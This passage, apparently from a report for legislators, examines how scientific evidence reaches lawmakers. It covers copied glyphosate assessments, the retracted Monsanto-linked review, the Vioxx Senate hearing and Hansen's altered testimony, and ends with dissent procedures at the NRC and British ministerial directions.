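The highest figure is the least worrying because the BfR had explained that it would reproduce the companies' summaries of their own studies and add its comments separately, and Weber and Burtscher-Schaden confirmed that it had done so. The BfR gave readers no such explanation in the chapters on published studies. All 58 reliability ratings of those studies came from the application, and none rated a study as both relevant and reliable. The BfR had even copied the companies' explanation of how they had assessed the literature and presented it as its own method.

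This misled the epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser, who submitted written evidence to a committee of the German parliament accusing the BfR of inventing faults in published studies. The companies had written the passages he quoted, but he could not tell that from the assessment.

The BfR replied that regulators commonly include passages from an application after checking them. EFSA took the same view, saying that a national agency can adopt a summary it agrees with. According to BfR, the EU had used the same procedure for more than 450 other substances. In a statement carried by Seed World, BfR also rejected the charge of deliberate deception, pointing out that its text was a draft and had gone through several rounds of peer review and a public consultation. BfR (2019) replied in an open letter to one of the members who had commissioned the analysis.

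This defence doesn't explain why the BfR failed to mark the copied text, and the Environment Agency's chapters show that such extensive copying was avoidable. Still, copying a summary is a reasonable way to save time, and a summary isn't wrong just because the BfR agreed with it. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden also argued that the practice had influenced the BfR's conclusions. Their percentages cannot prove that, because the BfR might have reached the same conclusions if it had written its own text. Burtscher-Schaden works for the Austrian branch of Friends of the Earth, so it is helpful that the two published their raw data.

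### What the EU changed

The European Parliament set up a special committee on pesticide approvals in 2018, but its hearings did not establish who wrote the German text. Bart Staes, one of the committee's two rapporteurs, presented the plagiarism analysis on 15 January 2019, according to Greens/EFA's *Glyphosate renewal rife with chemical industry influence* (2019). The next day Parliament adopted the committee's report, which called for public access to the studies behind each approval.

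Later that year the EU passed Regulation 2019/1381, known as the transparency regulation. It applies to applications made since 27 March 2021 and changes several things for anyone checking a company's claim:

- EFSA must publish the studies that support an application early in the review, apart from information it accepts as confidential.
- Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of studies they commission for an application before the work starts. If a company runs five tests and submits three, the register will show that two are missing.
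- EFSA must consult the public on the studies a company plans for a renewal.
- In exceptional cases, the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies to verify evidence.

Notification is probably the most useful of these changes, because publishing studies can't reveal the ones a company left out. However, the regulation does not require an agency to mark text it has copied from an application, so it would not have prevented Greiser's mistake. It also came too late for the latest glyphosate renewal, which companies had applied for before 2021 and the EU granted for ten years in 2023.

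### The retracted review

For 25 years, one of the most cited papers on glyphosate's safety was a review by Williams, Kroes and Munro, which found no significant risk to human health. *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, the journal that published the review, retracted it in late 2025. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, the editor, Martin van den Berg, wrote that the authors had relied only on unpublished studies from Monsanto, then the maker of Roundup, and had ignored other long-term studies. Nestle (2026) lists further reasons from the notice, including possible undisclosed payments and uncertainty about which parts Monsanto employees had written.

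The main evidence about who wrote the 2000 paper had been public since 2017. In an email quoted in The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), a Monsanto scientist proposed paying outside researchers to "edit & sign their names" to work that company staff would do, and said Monsanto had handled the 2000 paper this way.

In July 2026, 66 toxicologists and other signatories, including Borgert and Abdollahi, demanded in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal reverse the retraction. They argued that the notice identified no scientific error and that Monsanto could not have supplied the missing studies because they belonged to competitors. Regulators who later saw all the data had reached similar conclusions, and an inquiry by Williams's medical college had found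 no support for the ghostwriting claim. Ten signatories disclosed links to glyphosate or to organisations with a possible interest in it.

The objectors are right that the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. The paper was a review with no new experiments, and van den Berg took no position on cancer. The objectors also argue that the paper's conclusions were sound, but sound conclusions would not show who wrote the paper. A legislator in 2001 who saw three academic names on the paper could reasonably have counted it as independent support for Monsanto's position.

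### American agencies disagree in public

In June 2022, a federal appeals court struck down EPA's cancer finding, partly because the agency had departed from its own guidelines, and the finding has been under review since. Whitehurst and Lieb (2026) reported in *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller* that on 25 June 2026 the Court blocked thousands of lawsuits claiming that Roundup's maker had failed to warn users about cancer. EPA's assessment matters more now that fewer cases are reaching juries.

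In August, EPA (2026) published a list of the studies it found in the open literature and invited the public to suggest others. It asked for each study's underlying data or instructions for getting them. The following month, it agreed to share research with the Department of Health and Human Services while keeping sole authority over the decision. Neeley (2026) reports in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* that EPA had planned to finish its new assessment in late 2026 but now expects to finish early in 2027.

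In November, another part of the government, the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), reached a different provisional view in three papers on the existing evidence about glyphosate and cancer, which it released before peer review. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) reported that the papers found a positive association between glyphosate and cancers of the blood and lymph systems. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) contrasted this result with what it called EPA's "industry-influenced claims". It mentioned that the human studies were somewhat inconsistent but left out NIEHS's statement that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out".

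That sentence is central to the opposing case in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026), a blog post by an Australian epidemiologist. He noted that the two human studies NIEHS rated most highly showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the main cancer in dispute. NIEHS's summary paper said that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", which is weaker than either IARC's wording or the campaigners'. According to NIEHS's *Protocol Development* page, the team had planned to assign a formal level of evidence but dropped this step when it decided to publish in journals. Lawmakers therefore have no official NIEHS grade to compare with IARC's.

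The government funded these reviews, and it too had a stake in the findings. According to NIEHS, the health department requested them in late 2025. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had argued for years that glyphosate was dangerous. EPA also has critics, including chemical reviewers on its staff who have complained of pressure from managers. A "funder" column should name the government body that requested a study as well as any company that paid for one.

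A large rat study published in 2025 found tumours at doses that the EU considers safe, according to PAN Europe's *New scientific publication confirms glyphosate causes cancer at EU “safe” exposure levels*. Health Nerd replied that the increases were inconsistent and mostly occurred at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, or 3.75 grams a day for a 75-kilogram adult. The BfR saw no reason to change its assessment and asked for the raw data. That request is fair, but outsiders could not get the raw data for most of the companies' unpublished studies when regulators first relied on them.

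### How far does funding predict results?

The best general evidence comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

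If 50 percent of independent studies favoured a product, we would therefore expect about 64 percent of sponsored studies to favour it. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, about four in five of the favourable sponsored results would have been favourable anyway (1 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 0.79). A legislator who ignored every sponsored study would discard a lot of accurate information.

The gap can be much wider in toxicology. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005) reviewed 115 animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They found harmful or other significant effects in 94 of the 104 government-funded studies and in none of the 11 industry-funded ones. Eleven is a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a complete split.

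Companies object that their studies differ from independent ones in more than funding. Regulators expect company studies to follow Good Laboratory Practice, rules on record-keeping and procedure introduced after laboratories falsified results. Sponsored studies also tend to use standard methods and larger groups of animals, which should produce fewer false alarms than small academic experiments. Some of the gap could therefore come from weak independent studies rather than biased sponsored ones.

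Critics reply that good records don't make a test sensitive. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that many of the negative studies used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. A laboratory could follow every rule with such rats and still find no effect. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* adds that regulators often give little weight to sound published studies only because they did not follow the laboratory rules. In medicine, Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, so poor technique is unlikely to explain their favourable results. Choices that those measures miss, such as the comparison product, may matter more.

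A study's funding is a reason to check how it was designed, but a poor substitute for checking. Any summary that names the funder also needs to describe the study's methods, because doctors in experiments have marked down industry-funded trials even when the methods were good.

### A summary table for lawmakers

An agency could put most of this on one page. For each study or group of similar studies, a legislator needs to know who funded it, what type of study it was, whether outsiders can get the data, what it found, and why the agency included or excluded it. Three groups of genotoxicity tests from Benbrook's count show how this would look for glyphosate:

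| Study type | Funder | Public data? | Result | EPA's decision and reason | IARC's decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial tests of pure glyphosate | Sponsors | Mostly unpublished | 0 of 23 positive | Included: tests of the active ingredient | Excluded: not in the open literature |
| Micronucleus tests of weedkillers in live mammals | Not recorded | Papers public; data not recorded | 7 of 13 positive | Listed in an appendix with little weight: focus on pure glyphosate | Included: published tests of products in use |
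| Genetic damage in people exposed to weedkillers | Not recorded | Papers public; data not recorded | Positive in 4 of 5 groups | Little or no weight: same focus | Included, with considerable weight: direct evidence from people |

Benbrook separated sponsors' tests from published ones but did not record who had paid for the published ones, so a committee would have to ask. The last two columns also need to show how much weight each study received, not just that it was "included", because EPA listed many tests of finished weedkillers that barely affected its conclusion.

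The agency should state above the table whether it is assessing hazard or risk and for whom. It should also name whoever drafted each entry and mark any wording taken from an applicant.

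## Testimony before a committee

A hearing lets legislators ask an assessment's author where a number came from and whether anyone changed the text, instead of relying on the written version alone. Two American government scientists, David Graham and James Hansen, told senators at hearings things their superiors had not approved. Later evidence supported both men on the main danger each had warned about, though Graham also gave an estimate that went further than his evidence.

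### The Vioxx hearing

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in May 1999. It relieved pain no better than older drugs, but it caused fewer stomach ulcers. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after the APPROVe trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack or stroke compared with a placebo. Seven weeks later, on 18 November, the Senate Finance Committee questioned the FDA and Merck about what they had known. *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005) is the transcript of that hearing.

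Graham had worked at the FDA for 20 years and was associate director for science in its Office of Drug Safety, which looked for problems with drugs already on sale. His office had no power to act on what it found and had to persuade the Office of New Drugs, which had approved those drugs. Graham told the senators that this was a conflict of interest and that the FDA was "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx".

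Graham testified first, alongside two academics, Bruce Psaty and Gurkipal Singh. Sandra Kweder, acting director of the Office of New Drugs, testified next, followed by Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin. The printed record lists both Graham and Kweder as "agency witnesses", although only Kweder spoke for the FDA. When Senator Orrin Hatch suggested that Graham was representing the agency, Graham corrected him immediately.

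### What Graham's study found

The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a Merck trial with about 8,000 patients. In 2000 it showed that the heart attack rate was about five times as high among patients on a high dose of Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller (0.74 versus 0.15 per 100 patients a year). This difference was based on only about 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. Most people took lower doses, and Graham wanted to know whether these were dangerous too.

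He and Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, studied the records of 1.39 million of its members in California. They included 26,748 people who had taken Vioxx and 40,405 who had taken its main rival, Celebrex, according to a news summary carried by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. High doses of Vioxx tripled the risk of a heart attack. The risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high with high doses of Vioxx as with Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high with lower doses, according to his written statement, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004).

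This was an observational study, so doctors rather than chance had decided who took which drug. Graham told the senators that his team had data on 23 risk factors for heart attacks but not on obesity. He justified the study by pointing out that Merck's trials had mostly left out people with heart disease, and many of the people who later took Vioxx had it.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Graham told the committee that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. When the chairman, Charles Grassley, asked about the figure, he replied: "You do it on a spread sheet. It is mathematics." The calculation has three inputs:

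extra cases = years of use × baseline risk per year × (relative risk − 1).

Graham said that he took the relative risks from Merck's own trials, which gave about 5 for high doses (VIGOR) and 2 for lower doses (APPROVe). He also said that high doses made up 15 to 20 percent of use. If we take 17.5 percent, the average extra risk is

(0.175 × 4) + (0.825 × 1) ≈ 1.53 times the baseline.

American doctors wrote 106.7 million prescriptions for Vioxx, according to HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease*. If each lasted a month, patients took the drug for about 8.9 million years in total.

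Graham did not tell the senators what baseline risk he had used. Working backwards, 88,000 extra cases would require a baseline of about 0.65 percent a year, and 139,000 would require about 1 percent. Psaty's written statement to the same hearing contains three other rates that someone could reasonably have used, and they give very different totals:

| Baseline group | Events per 100 people a year | Extra cases from the same formula |
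|---|---|---|
| Naproxen patients in VIGOR | 0.15 | About 20,000 |
| Placebo patients in APPROVe (includes strokes) | 0.48 | About 65,000 |
| Naproxen users in the community | 1.16 | About 157,000 |

The VIGOR patients were unusually healthy, so the first total is almost certainly too low. In one study that Psaty cited, 42 percent of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease, which supports a higher baseline. Graham's range was therefore plausible. But a senator who heard "88,000 to 139,000" could easily have assumed it covered all the uncertainty, even though the choice of baseline alone could change the estimate almost eightfold.

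In a September memo based on the Kaiser study, Graham had estimated 27,785 extra cases from 92.8 million prescriptions. He told the committee that this estimate was "extremely conservative" and that using the risks from Merck's trials gave a more realistic figure. By the formula above, however, the trial risks and the extra prescriptions would only raise 27,785 to about 55,000. The rest of the increase must come from a higher baseline or some other assumption that changed. Nobody on the committee asked about this, though Graham's earlier estimate should have prompted the question.

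### Jetliners and bullets

To convey the size of the estimate, Graham compared it to 500 to 900 aircraft "dropping from the sky", or two to four every week for five years. In his written statement, he asked readers to ignore the difference in death rates between a heart attack and a plane crash, but he left that caveat out when he spoke.

The difference between heart attacks and deaths matters a lot, because most people survive a heart attack. Graham said that 30 to 40 percent of those affected had probably died. Counting only those deaths would reduce his comparison to between one and three aircraft every two weeks. That would still be a disaster, and the smaller number would have been easier to defend.

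Graham also compared the FDA's standard of proof to a gun with 100 chambers. He said the agency would call the gun loaded with 95 bullets in it, but with 90 would call it empty and the drug safe. Graham was right that weak evidence of harm does not show that a drug is safe. But his comparison wrongly treats a *p* value of 0.10, which just misses the usual threshold, as a 90 percent chance that the drug is harmful. A *p* value of 0.10 means that a harmless drug would produce a difference at least that large 10 percent of the time. The chance that the drug is harmful also depends on how likely the harm seemed beforehand.

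### Three accounts on the same day

| Question | Graham | Kweder, for the FDA | Gilmartin, for Merck |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people did Vioxx harm? | 88,000 to 139,000 | Gave no figure and called Graham's a mathematical model | Said that no reliable estimate was possible |
| Why did VIGOR show a fivefold difference? | Vioxx raised the risk | The high dose was a concern, but the trial did not settle the risk at lower doses | Naproxen lowered the risk |
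| When did the danger at ordinary doses become clear? | Before the withdrawal, from his study and others | September 2004, from APPROVe | September 2004, from APPROVe |
| Did the FDA's system work? | No, it was "broken" | "Very well" | The FDA was a "very tough regulator" |

Kweder said of Graham's figures that "these are not real deaths", and pointed out that the death rates in the two groups in the VIGOR trial were equal. This is weak evidence, because patients stayed in the trial for only about eight months on average and few of them died. She correctly described the estimate as a model, but a model can still describe real people. Doctors can't tell which of their patients would have had a heart attack without Vioxx, so any national total has to be calculated.

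Her stronger point was that the Kaiser study had found a similar risk for ordinary doses of Vioxx and for two older painkillers, naproxen and diclofenac. If patients had taken one of those instead, many of the extra heart attacks might have happened anyway. Kweder also reminded the committee that Vioxx had a proven benefit for the stomach, which Graham's total left out.

Gilmartin called all the estimates "just speculation". When Grassley asked how Merck could object to other people's figures without having its own, he repeated that the data did not allow an estimate.

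### What a senator could check

Simple arithmetic was enough to resolve the dispute over naproxen. For naproxen alone to explain a fivefold difference, it would have to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks. Singh told the committee that aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents about 20 to 35 percent. If naproxen prevented 25 percent, as aspirin might, Vioxx would still have multiplied the risk by about 3.7.

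Gilmartin also said that the studies Merck submitted for approval had shown no difference in heart problems between Vioxx and placebo. Psaty's written statement reported that in the six-week studies, 1 of the 412 patients on placebo had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12 of the 1,631 on Vioxx, a rate three times as high. But if Vioxx had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The studies were too small to show either harm or safety, as an FDA reviewer had written before approval. Senator John Breaux read the reviewer's warning aloud and asked Kweder how the agency could have approved the drug anyway. She answered that the concern was theoretical at the time.

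Psaty told the committee that high doses of Vioxx brought a "375 percent increase" in risk, but a risk 3.75 times as high is a 275 percent increase. HealthDay later made the same mistake with Graham's published result. Members can avoid this confusion by asking for the number of cases per 1,000 patients. By Psaty's figures, if 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR took Vioxx rather than naproxen for a year, they would have 24 fewer stomach and bowel events, about 8 of them serious, and 6 more heart attacks.

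Senators also had to take other claims on trust. The FDA had put Graham's memo online about two weeks before, but the patient records behind it were not public. Merck's claim about 28,000 trial patients was just as hard to verify during the hearing. A court order barred staff from copying or removing many of the committee's own exhibits. Hatch said three of his staff had spent several days on the documents and got through less than a third.

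Graham and Kweder also disagreed about whether he had changed his conclusions freely. He testified that managors had pressed him to soften a conference poster's conclusion that nobody should take the high dose, and that he gave way because he feared the data would otherwise never appear. Kweder wrote in a statement to the committee that he "chose to revise his conclusions voluntarily" after colleagues raised scientific questions. Both descriptions can fit the same events, and the internal e-mails were the best evidence of how much choice he had.

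### The attacks on Graham and how his numbers have held up

The evening before the hearing, the FDA's acting head, Lester Crawford, reportedly called Graham "a maverick who did not follow Agency protocols". Grassley read this out and replied that Graham's supervisor had called the paper "an excellent study". Hatch asked whether one of Graham's co-authors had worked for lawyers suing Merck. Graham said the co-author, Wayne Ray, had been a paid consultant to Pfizer, the maker of Celebrex. He had not known this when he invited Ray onto the team, but he thought the study's design protected it from bias. It was fair to ask about these possible conflicts of interest, but neither was evidence of an error in the study.

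Graham had also submitted the paper to *The Lancet*, which accepted it after peer review while his managers were still withholding clearance. His co-author David Campen called internal FDA e-mails "an effort to delay publication of our study", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*.

The journal published the study in February 2005. Graham, Campen and colleagues reported that the risk with high doses of Vioxx was 3.58 times that with Celebrex, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.27 to 10.11. At lower doses it was 1.47 times as high, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.17. The study gave good evidence that high doses were dangerous, but its estimate of the size of the risk was very imprecise. The result for lower doses, which most people took, narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 8,143 patients in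 the study who had serious heart disease events, 27 percent died, slightly below the 30 to 40 percent that Graham had given the senators. The national estimate was almost unchanged, at 88,000 to 140,000.

The study's relative risk had changed to 1.34 after the team corrected its criteria for including patients, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx*. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2005) soon found a similar risk in a larger British study, which examined 9,218 first heart attacks among patients of 367 general practices. Current Vioxx users had 1.32 times the risk of people who had not taken it recently. The figure for diclofenac was 1.55, which supports Kweder's point about the alternatives.

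If we put 1.32 into the formula in place of the trial results and keep Graham's implied baselines, we get about 18,000 to 29,000 extra cases, close to his first estimate. Studies based on prescriptions may understate the risk, because some patients stop taking their tablets. Later evidence therefore supports Graham's claim that Vioxx harmed a very large number of people, probably tens of thousands, but it does not establish that the number was close to 100,000.

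Merck's account has held up less well. Gilmartin told the committee that the danger began only after 18 months of continuous use, which would have meant that most patients were not at risk. In reply to a similar suggestion, Singh said that the risk in VIGOR appeared at about six weeks. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected its report of APPROVe because of a statistical error and removed the claim about 18 months.

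### Hansen's 99 percent

James Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which models the climate. On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, he told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that he was 99 percent confident that the Earth's warming trend was real.

He based this on a comparison with natural variation. The world was about 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1951 to 1980. In that period, yearly temperatures had a standard deviation of about 0.13°C, so the warming was roughly three standard deviations:

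0.4 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 3.

Hansen put the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 percent. The weak point is his use of 30 years to measure natural variation, because the climate may also vary over longer periods.

Hansen's 99 percent applied only to the existence of the warming trend. He gave no percentage for its cause, but said he could link the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". He also told the senators that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect. Much of the public discussion mistakenly applied the 99 percent to the cause of the warming as well.

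Many climate scientists thought that Hansen had gone too far in what he said about the cause of warming. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, expected that it would take at least another decade to detect a stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally. Hansen turned out to be right, and in 2021 the IPCC called human influence on warming unequivocal. But the evidence available in 1988 may not have justified his confidence, and his colleagues could reasonably accept his data and still want more.

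### A question arranged in advance

On 8 May 1989 Hansen testified again, this time to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. His written statement, which had gone to the White House budget office, OMB, for clearance, described what his models predicted as greenhouse gases increased, including more severe droughts in some regions and heavier storms. OMB added a passage calling these results estimates from evolving computer models and "not reliable predictions". It also had him say that the relative contributions of human and natural processes were unknown.

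Hansen objected, but the additions stayed. Before the hearing, he told Gore which passages others had added and suggested that Gore ask about them. *The New York Times* published the story on the morning of the hearing.

Gore pointed out that the statement seemed to contradict itself. Hansen answered that he had not written the added paragraph, that it came from OMB's review, and that he did not agree with it. The committee's record then contained both the cleared text and his correction. The White House acknowledged the change and defended it by saying that scientists held different views about global warming.

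Climate models in 1989 were poor at predicting rainfall in particular regions. The Office of Management and Budget could have made that point in its own statement. Instead, it wrote the caveat into James Hansen's testimony as if it were his, so senators would have mistaken the administration's opinion for a scientist's doubt about his own work.

Hansen's method has a serious weakness because it needed a senator willing to ask. Gore was a Democrat who wanted action on climate change and was facing a Republican White House. A scientist who alerts only sympathetic members will soon look partisan, even if the correction is accurate.

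A committee can ask every official witness, "Does any part of your written statement differ from your own technical judgment?" Witnesses then don't have to arrange for someone to ask them. The Senate Armed Services Committee similarly asks nominees for senior military posts to agree to give their personal views when asked, even if these differ from the administration's. Such questions won't help if witnesses fear for their careers.

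### How direct questions work and go wrong

A direct question gives officials a reason to say something they could not volunteer. Senator Max Baucus asked Kweder why the Office of Drug Safety should not be independent of the office that approved drugs. She first said she hoped an outside study would address this. He asked for her own opinion, and she said the system worked very well. When he asked again, she said she had no objection to an independent office and that the idea was worth examining.

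It is hard to judge how much weight to give Kweder's answer to Baucus, because she cited public concern rather than evidence about how the two offices worked, and the question was largely one of policy. Baucus later asked her about a bill to limit damages for people injured by approved drugs. She said that it did not make sense to her, then that she was unsure, and then that it was "a slippery slope". She had no special knowledge of the subject, and a British official would have referred the question to a minister.

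Questions about facts produced firmer answers. Hatch asked Kweder whether Merck had acted responsibly once it recognised the problem, and she said yes. Grassley pointed out that her answer left out the years before the withdrawal. Kweder repeated that Merck had acted responsibly, but added that changing the label had taken "much longer than usual". She said label changes normally took several months at most, and this one had taken about two years from the first VIGOR results. She probably would not have mentioned the delay if Grassley had not followed up.

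Under questioning, a witness may also say more than he or she is ready to support. Graham had said that five other drugs needed serious review, and Senator Jeff Bingaman asked him to name them. He named Meridia, Crestor, Accutane, Bextra and Serevent. He did not mention that he had not fully evaluated them all until Bingaman asked what the FDA should do about each one. He said he had been reluctant to name them because of the possible effect on share prices.

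Kweder told Baucus that she had no reason to think the five drugs named in the warnings were more worrying than others, but two of them later left the American market. Pfizer withdrew Bextra within five months, in April 2005, and Meridia followed in 2010. Crestor remained in wide use as a cholesterol drug. Bingaman would have learned more if he had first asked how strong the evidence was against each drug.

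In the Larkfield case, a committee member could ask institute staff which assumption most affects their count of harmful answers. Nobody asked Graham the same question about his estimate.

### Oaths, panels and written follow-up

No oath appears in the Vioxx record. Some committees swear in witnesses, who can then be charged with perjury if they lie. Knowingly making a false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath. But an oath does not prevent honest mistakes, and Graham, Kweder and Gilmartin may all have believed what they said. It also does little when a witness has not checked the facts. Grassley asked Gilmartin whether a Merck-sponsored study had found a 35 percent higher risk of acute heart problems, and whether the company had known this since November 2003. Gilmartin replied that he did not know the results.

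Grassley had prepared for this by asking Graham about the same study that morning. Graham confirmed that its results were "virtually identical" to his own. The main advantage of separate panels was that senators had this independent account before Merck's chief executive spoke. Kweder and Gilmartin could also hear the criticisms and reply to them.

Graham had no chance to respond when Kweder dismissed his estimate, because he had already left the witness table and the committee did not call him back. Hatch complained that the FDA and Merck testified last, when members might have left, and one senator did leave before anyone had testified. A short final session with Graham and Kweder together would have let members ask both about the missing baseline. Some officials would find it hard to contradict a superior face to face, so the committee should let them testify separately first.

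Questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing after a hearing, are useful when nobody in the room has the facts. Grassley showed Kweder the minutes of a call between the FDA and Merck, which recorded that Merck would critique Graham's unpublished paper for the agency. He asked whether this was common practice. Kweder had not seen the document before, so Grassley told her to answer in writing.

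The delay gives an agency time to find the right answer, but also time for officials to clear it. Members can't press a witness who writes a vague reply, and few people will read it. The FDA's answers to Grassley and Baucus appear on pages 166 to 188 of a volume published the following year. A committee that wants a usable answer should ask for a specific number or document, set a deadline, and require the reply to name the person who supplied the technical content.

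## Recorded dissent and protected disclosure

A committee can question only the officials it knows about. Staff whose agency has rejected their view have two other ways to reach lawmakers. One is recorded dissent, a signed disagreement that stays in the agency's official file with the agency's answer. The other is protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employee cannot legally be punished for making. Some agencies let staff record a dissent about almost any technical judgment, but the law protects a disclosure only if it concerns something seriously wrong.

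### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, has an unusually detailed procedure for recording disagreement, called the differing professional opinion, or DPO. Under the governing directive, NRC (2023), almost any employee or contractor can use it to challenge a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. Commissioners and staff appointed to confidential or policy-making posts cannot use it. Staff who object to a draft use a separate procedure called non-concurrence.

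A DPO goes through these steps:

1. The employee normally talks to managers first, then files a form setting out the agency's position, their own view and what could happen if the agency does not change course.
2. A programme manager screens the form and may try to settle the matter informally.
3. A panel, usually of three people, takes up the case. The filer can nominate candidates, and one of them should normally get a seat. The filer's immediate supervisor can't chair it.
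4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the filer, investigates and writes a report.
5. The director of the responsible office, or a deputy, decides and explains the decision in writing. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.

Staff who file a dissent must still carry out work that follows from a decision they think is wrong, but they keep their right to take safety concerns to Congress.

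While a case is open, the NRC restricts access to the case papers. Once it closes, the filer can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their name. Managers have the final say on release and can remove sensitive passages. A published file contains the dissent, the panel's report and the director's reasons, so a lawmaker can read both sides together. If the NRC is consulting the public on a document challenged in a published DPO, its official notice must refer to the file.

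### How often decisions change

The NRC's published figures do not show how often staff dissents succeed. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) reviewed 47 cases filed since 1994 and recommended special awards for two filers whose dissents had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions". Those two filers represent 4 percent of the cases, but the true share of successful dissents may be higher because the reviewers were looking for staff who deserved more recognition, not counting every changed decision.

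A later self-assessment, NRC (2014), counted 28 DPOs since 2004 and 24 decisions, but did not report how many had changed anything. Seven of the nine filers who answered a survey thought the process had added value to the final decision. The survey went only to filers who still worked at the agency, so it left out anyone who had resigned in frustration.

In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) found that the people he interviewed at the NRC broadly agreed that the agency would keep its dissent procedure even if no dissent ever succeeded, because staff should get a formal answer. The filers mostly doubted that the procedure was effective, while the managers who decided cases mostly complained about how much time it took.

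Few NRC staff file differing professional opinions (DPOs). The agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* lists 3, 1, 4 and 11 for 2014 to 2017. Most disagreements are probably settled in conversation, but fear may also discourage filing. In the 2014 assessment, 18 percent of staff worried that filing could harm their careers and another 46 percent were unsure. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that only 68 percent of those surveyed in 2015 felt able to raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Retaliation seems to have been much rarer than the fear of it, since the internal study Lochbaum obtained found five possible cases in three years.

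### A dissent that lost but left a useful file

In December 2016 an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one of its two generators out of action. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved both requests. Troy Pruett, the NRC manager responsible for the plant's inspectors, filed two differing professional opinions (DPOs) arguing that the approvals departed from the agency's own rules and practice.

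According to *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), the panel supported many of Pruett's points. Guidance told staff not to review requests for more than 14 days. Staff had not independently checked the owner's risk calculation before the first approval, and the NRC had refused a very similar request from another plant. The panel still concluded, though not unanimously, that the approvals were right. Pruett had nominated one of its four members, and managers had chosen the other three.

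Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, could not see how the panel had reached that conclusion. One possible explanation is that an agency can depart from guidance without making a reactor unsafe. But the panel also said that staff should document and justify such departures. A member of Congress could use the file to ask why staff had not done so, without having to decide whether Pruett was right about the generator.

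The director did not decide the case until 28 June 2017, long after the 62 days had run out. Delays like this were one reason the NRC overhauled the program in March 2026, a change described in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The target time for a DPO fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, depending on the issue's importance for safety. Congress had asked for a process proportionate to the safety stakes, and a presidential order had called for a more efficient agency.

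A reply within a month could have reached the NRC while Palo Verde's generator was still out of service. Replying that quickly also leaves much less time for a difficult question, since the panel alone had 75 business days under the 2023 directive. The agency tested the new approach on two non-concurrences, which are disputes over drafts and were already quicker to resolve. They took 7.5 days on average. A new screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance for safety. The ranking affects how much effort the agency spends on an answer, so it should be part of the published file.

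### Britain's ministerial directions

Britain has a narrower procedure that brings an objection to Parliament's attention without anyone asking. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its top official, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. If the accounting officer thinks a proposal is unlawful, improper, unfeasible or poor value for money, they ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead. As the Institute for Government explains, the official then carries out the decision, but the minister is responsible for it.

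According to the UK government's *Public spending*, the official should have the direction published as soon as possible, unless confidentiality serves a broader public interest. A copy goes to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads Parliament's spending watchdog and informs the Public Accounts Committee. Peter Riddell told Civil Service World that officials have a personal reason to use the procedure, because a direction protects them when the committee later asks why they spent the money.

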